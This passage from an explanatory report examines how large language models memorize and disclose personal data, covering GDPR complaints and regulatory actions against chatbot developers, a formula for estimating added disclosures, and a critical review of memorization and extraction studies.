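Winograd says these duties are hard to divide in practice. If a developer licenses a pretrained model to companies that fine-tune it, reliable deletion might require both the developer and each company to retrain. With 100 licensees, one deletion request could require pretraining the model again and then repeating all 100 fine-tunings. No licensee could do this alone, because it has neither the original training data nor the money to pretrain. A company that deploys someone else's model can realistically filter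 outputs, pass requests on to the developer and switch to a corrected version when one exists.

### How requests and complaints have fared

The best-known complaints are about false statements, so they show little about withdrawing a true detail that a model has memorized. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible, and had not adequately answered Schrems's request for access to his data. Access should be easier to provide than correction or erasure, at least for training data, because a developer can search its own training set for one person's phone number.

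noyb (2025) brought a second complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, under the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. ChatGPT had stated that he murdered two of his children and went to prison. The story was an invention, but Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, notes that it included his full name and resembled his real life in some respects. By October 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the case.

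OpenAI has since updated its model so that it no longer makes the claim about Holmen. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports noyb's objection that the false information may still exist in the training data, and its request that the regulator order OpenAI to delete it and fine-tune the model. If the model invented the murders, there is probably no page about them to delete, so fine-tuning the model or blocking the statement would help Holmen more. In Peter W.'s case, a page with his number does exist, and the developer could find it and leave it out of the next model's training data.

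Regulators' guidance has not always made such requests easier. As Winograd describes its position in 2023, the UK's regulator distinguished models that contain personal data by design from those that contain it by accident. It said that people's rights over accidental data may be difficult or impossible to fulfill, and that a request may have no clear basis unless the person can show that their data can be inferred from the model. Few people could show this. France's regulator took a similar position. The EDPB's later test is more favorable to people making requests because it expects the company to document that its model is anonymous.

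Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest. In 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT and told OpenAI to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically infeasible. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million after finding that it had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data, along with violations involving transparency, a data breach and age checks. The fine was not about erasing anyone's data from a model. The Court of Rome annulled it on March 18, 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Garante's decision the only final one any European authority had made under the GDPR about the period of ChatGPT's launch. When that commentary appeared, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, and the court had not published its reasons, so it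 was unclear whether the judges had rejected the findings or only the size of the fine.

Regulators have achieved more by intervening early. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI introduced a way to opt out of training. In June 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with a better way to object and measures to remove identifying details and filter outputs. X agreed in September 2024 to stop using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, after the same regulator took it to court. These agreements cover data that companies hold about their own users, so they do not help someone whose details a crawler copied from another person's website years ago. The EDPB suggests that developers could keep opt-out lists for scraped data too.

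The law may also change. King and Saade wrote in April 2026 that the future of a proposal to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data was uncertain. The amendments still seemed to be under negotiation around September, when noyb's *AI* reported on a leaked proposal that Ireland, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, had made to member states. noyb wrote that the proposal would put the interest of AI companies in making profits above Europeans' fundamental rights. Either change would weaken requests for erasure. Under a narrower definition, fewer models would count as containing personal data. If training on scraped data were more clearly lawful, fewer people could demand erasure on the ground that it was unlawful.

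### Whether the law should act on weights or on disclosures

King and Saade conclude that current methods of building foundation models are fundamentally incompatible with two principles of the GDPR. Data minimization requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose, and purpose limitation requires it to use the data only for purposes it has stated. A developer that copies much of the web to build a general-purpose model can hardly satisfy either. But King and Saade acknowledge that European regulators accept that a legitimate interest can justify training, so the conflict is less absolute in law. Their conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about the principles' aims than as a claim that all training on web data is illegal.

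Winograd reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of someone asked for consent. She imagines a developer, "AI Lab", that gets permission from every user before training and then licenses the model to other companies. AI Lab cannot tell users what they are agreeing to, because it does not know who its future clients will be or everything the model will be able to do. A user might be willing to contribute to music recommendations but not to a weapon. Differential privacy would not answer this objection, because a user whose contribution was almost perfectly hidden would still have helped to build the weapon.

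Consent also loses much of its value if nobody can withdraw it. In another of Winograd's examples, Jane regrets her old social media posts, deletes her account and asks the platform to erase her data, but a model trained on the posts reflects them for as long as it exists. That may not be long for a commercial chatbot, since companies regularly replace their models, but copies of an open model can last indefinitely. Winograd's worry about permanence therefore applies most clearly to open models, although even in those a single deleted post may have left nothing that anyone can extract.

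The opposing view is that the law should ignore a model's weights and apply when the model discloses something. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), finds that US privacy law already works this way. Federal statutes regulate particular businesses, such as hospitals, banks and video services, and make them liable for misusing, disclosing or failing to protect identifiable information. None of these statutes treats a model's weights as a store of personal records. ICLE argues that regulating weights would hold back useful technology to prevent a rare harm.

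Some of the brief's evidence is weaker than it looks. The brief cites 0.1% as the rate of memorized output in the GPT-2 experiment by Carlini and colleagues, who considered that figure only a loose lower bound. It also lists phone numbers among highly predictable text, although their digits are close to random. But the case for regulating disclosures does not depend on that evidence. A phone number that nobody can extract from a model does not expose its owner, and retraining the model to remove it would waste a lot of money. A rule about outputs would also cover numbers that a chatbot found by live search or made up, and changing the training data cannot stop a chatbot from giving out either kind.

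US law covers few disclosures of this kind. Federal privacy laws mostly apply to particular kinds of business, such as hospitals, banks and video services, and a general-purpose chatbot that gives out a stranger's phone number is usually not acting as one of these. California's broader law gives people a right to delete information that a business collected from them, but it excludes much publicly available information, so it probably wouldn't cover a number that a crawler took from a public web page. ICLE reads that law as not covering model weights unless someone can reasonably link them to a person or they lead to a disclosure. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, makes that reading harder to defend as a general principle, because it recognizes that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. King and Saade note that the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies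 delete models as well as data when the companies had misled customers about how they used the data, but King and Saade think this is unlikely for scraped public pages.

A rule about disclosures also helps only after the model has revealed something and the person has found out. It works best against a company that runs a popular chatbot, which can block a number from the chatbot's output the same day, and worst for open models, because no single company controls what every copy produces. The last practical chance to protect someone from leaks by an open model is before its release, so King and Saade want developers to remove personal data before training and treat output filters as a supplement.

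They also want people to be able to make such requests without contacting each company separately. California already runs a platform where residents can send a deletion request to all the data brokers operating in the state, and the brokers must comply. With a similar register for model developers, Peter W. would not have to guess which of them had copied his six pages. Developers could check the register before each new round of pretraining, when removing his number would take very little effort, but this would not change the copies of GPT-2 that people have already downloaded.

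## How large the amplification is compared with the original publication

The most direct way to measure amplification would be to choose a set of facts about some people, ask a model for those facts with search off, look for the same facts with a search engine, and count the ones only the model supplied. No published study of this kind has turned up, though one may exist. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compares language models and search engines as technologies, but does not compare what each returns about the same people. Chen and colleagues came closer in *Profiling for Pennies*. They tested human experts and chatbots with search off on the same 30 computer scientists, but did not ask both the same list of questions.

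Without a direct comparison, it is still possible to work out what would have to be true for the amplification to be large.

### Counting added disclosures

For one product and one personal detail, the expected number of added disclosures in a year is

N × q × p × (1 − s).

N is the number of questions people ask the product, and q is the share of those questions that could elicit the detail. The chance that the answer to such a question gives the detail correctly is p. Finally, s is the share of recipients who would have found the detail anyway. Adding up all the products and dividing by R, the number of people who read the original page that year, gives the relative amplification:

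amplification = Σ N · q · p · (1 − s) / R.

The table gives two hypothetical examples. In both, a phone number appears on a page with 200 readers a year, and ten products each answer 120 million questions a year. In the first, users name the number's owner and ask for their number. In the second, the models have memorized the number and wrongly give it as the number of various businesses.

| | Users ask for the person's number | Models offer it as a business line |
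|---|---|---|
| Questions to all ten products (N) | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Share that could elicit the number (q) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Questions that could elicit it | 120 | 1,200 |
| Chance that the answer contains it (p) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Answers that contain it | 6 | 240 |
| Recipients who would have found it anyway (s) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Added disclosures | 3 | 240 |
| Compared with 200 readers | 1.5% | 120% |

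The second total is 80 times the first, although no single change is extreme: q is ten times as large, p is four times as large and 1 − s is twice as large. The values are invented, so the examples show only how sensitive the total is to them. In the second example, p also needs a looser definition, because the phone number is real but is the wrong answer. Nobody looking for a pharmacy would otherwise have found this person's number, so s is zero.

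The second example counts as amplification by training only because the models memorized the number from a page. Nobody has established that this also happened with the number of Fernando, the Spanish engineer, so the formula cannot yet include the calls he received.

The percentage depends on how many people read the original page as much as on the models. For a page with 20,000 readers, 240 added disclosures would be an increase of only 1.2%, while for a page with two readers, three would be an increase of 150%. A high percentage may mean only that hardly anyone had read the page, so the number of disclosures matters too. Neither figure reflects who received the detail, and one disclosure to an angry former partner could do more harm than 240 to customers who call once and apologize.

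The formula also can't give a negative result, although a chatbot could in principle reduce exposure. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's phone number instead of using a search engine may give up when the chatbot refuses, as four of the five that Novak tested did. A full account would subtract those cases from the total.

### Which terms researchers have measured

Research on leaks mostly concerns p. A company that runs a chatbot can count N from its own records. It could estimate q by searching its logs for questions that might bring out private contact details. It could estimate s by giving a sample of similar users a search engine instead of the chatbot and counting how many find the detail.

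The value of p varies widely from person to person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures and found that they recalled gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. The models recognized even the figures whose pages drew the fewest views. But p was close to zero for the 30 computer scientists, although they are more visible than most people.

People with a large web presence are easier for a model to memorize and easier to find with a search engine, so p and s tend to rise together. This limits the amplification at both extremes. If p is 0.97 and s is 0.99 for a film star's birthplace, a thousand relevant questions would add about ten disclosures. For a private person's phone number on a single page, p might be 0.001 and s 0.2, and a thousand relevant questions would add about one disclosure.

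Amplification can be much larger when a detail appears many times in a place where few people look. For example, a former employee's phone number might appear in hundreds of quoted replies in a public archive of company emails. If p is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a thousand questions add 180 disclosures. These values are also invented, but the situation is plausible. In the tests on the Enron emails, models recovered about 27% of the addresses that appeared at least 50 times.

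### What GPT-4o associates with an ordinary name

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, by Staufer and Morehouse (2026), provides the most detailed evidence on people who are not famous. They adapted WikiMem, which requires direct access to a model's probabilities for whole sentences, to work on commercial models. They first tried the new method on eight models, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Then they let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names.

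Each participant entered a full name, chose three of 50 attributes and gave the true answers. The program then sent GPT-4o unfinished sentences, such as "Jane Doe's eye color is bl", and told it to complete the last word. It used up to five wordings for each attribute. Some of the sentences ended in the first two letters of the participant's true answer, and others in one of 20 random pairs of letters. The program scored each completion v by

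score(v) = 0.95 · c(v) / c_max + 0.05 · r(v),

where c(v) is the number of sentences that GPT-4o completed with v, and c_max is the count for the most frequent completion. The last term, r(v), is the average probability that GPT-4o gave to v, minus the probability it gave when the word "Person" replaced the name. Participants saw the five completions with the highest scores and judged whether they were correct.

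They judged 45% of the top guesses correct. For 11 of the 50 attributes, GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time.

| Attribute | People who chose it | Top guess correct | Said the fact was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% | 33% |
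| Hair color | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% | 50% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% | 73% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% | 50% |

Two of the 11 results mean very little. "Awards received" is based on two correct answers out of three. For "number of people killed", the right answer was presumably zero, which models had also answered about 80% of the time in the earlier test. A stranger might guess most of the other nine attributes.

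GPT-4o did badly on details that are harder to guess. It got 2 of 44 birth dates, 2 of 30 occupations and none of 47 heights right. It also got none of four phone numbers right, but four tests are too few to show much. Even if GPT-4o could give the correct number for a third of participants, it would miss all four about a fifth of the time.

### How much of this is guessing

GPT-4o did not do best on the facts that participants said were online, although it should have if it were recalling web pages about them. For occupation, field of work, employer, work location and academic degree combined, participants said that 67 of 88 facts were online, but GPT-4o got only 10 right. Only a third of those who tested eye color said it was online, yet GPT-4o got 72% of all the eye colors right. Part of the difference may come from the method, which tends to cut answers of several words down to one and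 so penalizes job titles and company names.

Names explain some of the correct answers. When participants thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, 50.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 28.4% when they thought it did not. The rarity of the name made little difference. Accuracy was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones, although a rare name should make it easier to recall pages about the right person.

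Staufer and Morehouse offer two results as evidence that GPT-4o did more than guess. The first is that 60.8% of its answers were correct when participants had seen or put the fact online, and 32.2% when they had not. But this comparison mixes different attributes. Most participants said their gender was online, and gender is easy to guess from a first name, while few said the same about their weight, which is hard to guess. A fairer test would compare accuracy on a single attribute, such as eye color, between people who have it online and people who don't.

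The second result is that GPT-4o remained fairly accurate for less common traits. It was usually right about people with blue eyes, which it could not have been by answering "brown" for everyone. However, the program had sent it the first two letters of the true answer. The random pairs always included at least one vowel, so they could never be "bl", "br" or "gr". The sentences for a participant with blue eyes therefore included some ending in "bl" and normally none ending in "br". GPT-4o could complete "bl" as "blue" without knowing anything about the person.

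Subtracting the result for "Person" was meant to remove such guesses, but it affects only the term that makes up 5% of the score. Staufer and Morehouse's checks on a Llama model also suggest that the random letters were weak alternatives to the true ones. With only the true letters, the method counted 53.0% of the sentence templates as memorized, and adding 20 random pairs changed this to 53.5%. They take the small change as a sign that 20 pairs were enough. For the same model and the same people, the original WikiMem method counted 5.6% of the templates for sex or gender as memorized, while the new one counted 53.9%.

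The letters would help most with attributes that have few possible values, and much less with a birth date or an occupation. The results roughly follow this pattern, but it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the letters. Researchers could test this by sending the same letters with an invented name and counting how often "blue" still came first.

GPT-4o answered less consistently about invented names than about the participants' names, and most consistently about famous names. This suggests that it associates something with some ordinary names. But an invented person has no true answers, so those prompts presumably contained only random letters, which could explain part of the gap. The evidence of memory is stronger for famous people, because the researchers scored 83% of the birth dates GPT-4o gave for them as correct. That figure may be too high, since their program accepted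 answers similar to the true one, and different dates can look similar.

Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method can't separate memory of one person from generalization over many similar people. They argue that the difference doesn't matter to the person concerned, because the model attaches the attribute to their name either way. But it matters for amplification, because anyone who knew the name could make the same generalization. Most of the 45% therefore probably shouldn't count toward p. Staufer and Morehouse also give no value for q, because they say they cannot predict how often such details come up in daily use.

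The participants called 4% of the outputs a privacy violation and 87% not a violation, and were unsure about the rest. Yet 72% of the participants wanted models to erase or correct personal data about them. They reported few violations partly because of what they chose to test. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers caused more concern than any other attribute, but only four of the 303 participants tested theirs.

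### How often ordinary use reproduces web text

Another way to estimate p is to measure how much web text of any kind models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a recommendation letter. Tramèr and Carlini also co-authored this study. The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches at least 50 characters long. On average, 7% to 15% of the output fell within such matches, depending on the model. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations between users and chatbots.

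Many of these matches are stock phrases that anyone might write, so the researchers made two comparisons. People doing similar writing tasks generally reproduced less web text than the models, except for some film reviewers who had plagiarized. The researchers also asked models for news articles about real events. Articles about events from before a model's training cutoff overlapped with web text almost twice as much as articles about later events, whose coverage the model could not have memorized. Researchers could test personal data the same way, by comparing how often a model produces details published shortly before its cutoff and shortly after it.

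Long matches are better evidence of memorization, and they are rare. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average for Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to 6%, but models still occasionally copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

These figures are a poor measure of how often personal data appears, because a ten-digit phone number is too short to count as a match by itself and a long match may contain only computer code. But they show that models reproduce memorized text in response to innocent requests, so a user's harmless intent does not guarantee that p is zero.

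In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided the uncertainty about training data by using three models whose complete training sets are public. They compared the models' outputs when prompted with everyday sentences that do not occur in the training data and when prompted with the openings of real training documents. At most 0.03% of outputs from everyday sentences were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs from real openings. Most memorization tests supply the opening of a training document, so they overstate how often an ordinary question is likely to produce copied training text.

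When given no prompt or only one common word, however, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did from real openings, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and training set. Most of this text was licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. Barmina and colleagues tested pretrained models not trained as chatbots, and their test sentences are not a sample of real users' questions, so the exact rates may not carry over to products.

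Real conversations would also be the natural data for measuring q, but public collections are far too small to measure it for one person. If one question in 10 million could elicit someone's number, 73,000 conversations with one question each would contain an expected 0.007 such questions. A collection of that size could show how often people ask about private individuals in general, which would at least put a rough limit on the average q.

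### The case that memorization is rare

Based on such findings, ICLE argues that models rarely memorize personal information. Its brief says that models mostly reproduce text that is highly repetitive or easy to predict, whereas a private person's details usually appear on few pages. The people most at risk are therefore those with a large online presence, such as academics and journalists. ICLE adds that many apparent leaks are guesses. A model that outputs that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago may just have combined a common name, a common profession and a big city. An older survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), likewise reported that the methods of the time mostly extracted random or fake details that belonged to no particular person.

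Much of this argument fits the evidence. In the Enron tests, models recovered only 0.2% of the email addresses that appeared once, and the Hubble researchers could barely detect biographies they had inserted once. The results for GPT-4o also support the point about guessing. If the people at most risk are already easy to find, s is high for them, which strengthens ICLE's case, though the brief doesn't mention this.

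ICLE also relies on newer models copying less than older ones. It cites the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which reports that Gemma 3 models reproduce long passages at a much lower rate than Google's earlier models. Google also checked the outputs it had classified as memorized with a program that detects personal information, and the program flagged nothing. This is fairly reassuring, because the program is designed to flag too much rather than too little. But Google checked only outputs that matched long stretches of training text, so it would have missed a phone number that a model reproduced in the middle of a newly written sentence.

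Some of the brief's figures hold up less well against the research behind them:

- **GPT-2.** The 0.1% rate that ICLE takes from the GPT-2 experiment is only a lower bound, since the researchers checked few of the samples. ICLE also says that confirming a match required access to the training data, but the researchers first found matches by searching the web.
- **Chatbots.** ICLE says that attacks on chat models yield memorized text at rates well below 1% of the output. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT in 2023 reported more than 5% for their strongest version.
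- **Random prompts.** ICLE says that these produce little or no verbatim text. Yet the GPT-2 researchers found memorized text in unprompted samples, which made up two-thirds of the total, and Barmina and colleagues found that unprompted models often copied as much as models given real openings. Since most of what they copied was repeated boilerplate, this result supports ICLE's broader claim about what models memorize.

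ICLE reports that recent large models continue about 1% to 4% of test passages word for word, a figure it attributes to the technical reports on Llama 3 and Gemma 3. As ICLE rightly warns, this is not the share of the training data that a model has memorized. The rate does not measure privacy risk either. It overstates leaks because most test passages contain no personal data, but it also understates them because a test for long exact copies misses short details in new sentences.

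These rates also have different denominators. One is a share of outputs and another is a share of test passages, so neither measures how many people a model exposes, even if the rate is perfectly accurate. A model could copy training text in 1% of its answers without revealing anyone's phone number, or copy almost nothing and still give out the same phone number every day.

### Vast use and uneven harm

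The usual reply to ICLE is that even a low rate produces many leaks when enough people use a product. For example, if 0.01% of answers contain a copied string of at least 1,000 characters, as in the study by Aerni and colleagues, a product that answers 120 million questions a year would produce about 12,000 such answers.

Heavier use of a chatbot does not by itself expose a person more, because most questions have nothing to do with any particular person. The exposure of someone's phone number depends on N × q, where N is the total number of questions and q is the share that could bring out the phone number. If traffic doubles because programmers ask more coding questions, N doubles and q falls by half, so the person is no more exposed than before. Heavy use matters most when ordinary questions can elicit a detail that nobody asked for. If a model associates someone's phone number with pharmacies,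 restaurants and car washes, it can come up whenever a user looks for one of those, and users ask far more such questions than questions about the phone number's owner.

A small average increase can also include serious harm to a few people. Suppose that the phone numbers of a million people are in the training data, each on a page with 200 readers a year, and that models add three million disclosures a year. That is an average of three per person, or 1.5%, as in the first worked example. Every person might have three, or 12,500 people (just over 1%) might have 240 each, as in the second example, and the rest none.

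The uneven version is more plausible because a model either retains a number well enough to reproduce it or, for most numbers, does not. Products that run on the same model also tend to share its leaks, so if one product gives out a person's number, that person is likely to hear from users of the others. Further training does not reliably prevent this. Barmina and colleagues tested a model and a version of it trained on 30 billion more tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish collection. The further-trained version reproduced long passages of the original training data only modestly less often.

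ICLE could answer that a problem affecting about 1% of people calls for a targeted remedy rather than restrictions on training. Severe cases are in some ways easier to deal with, because a person who gets 240 calls will notice, while someone whose number reached three strangers may never find out. The company can then block that number, but only if it responds to the complaint. The Reddit user who sent Google a removal request had received no reply.
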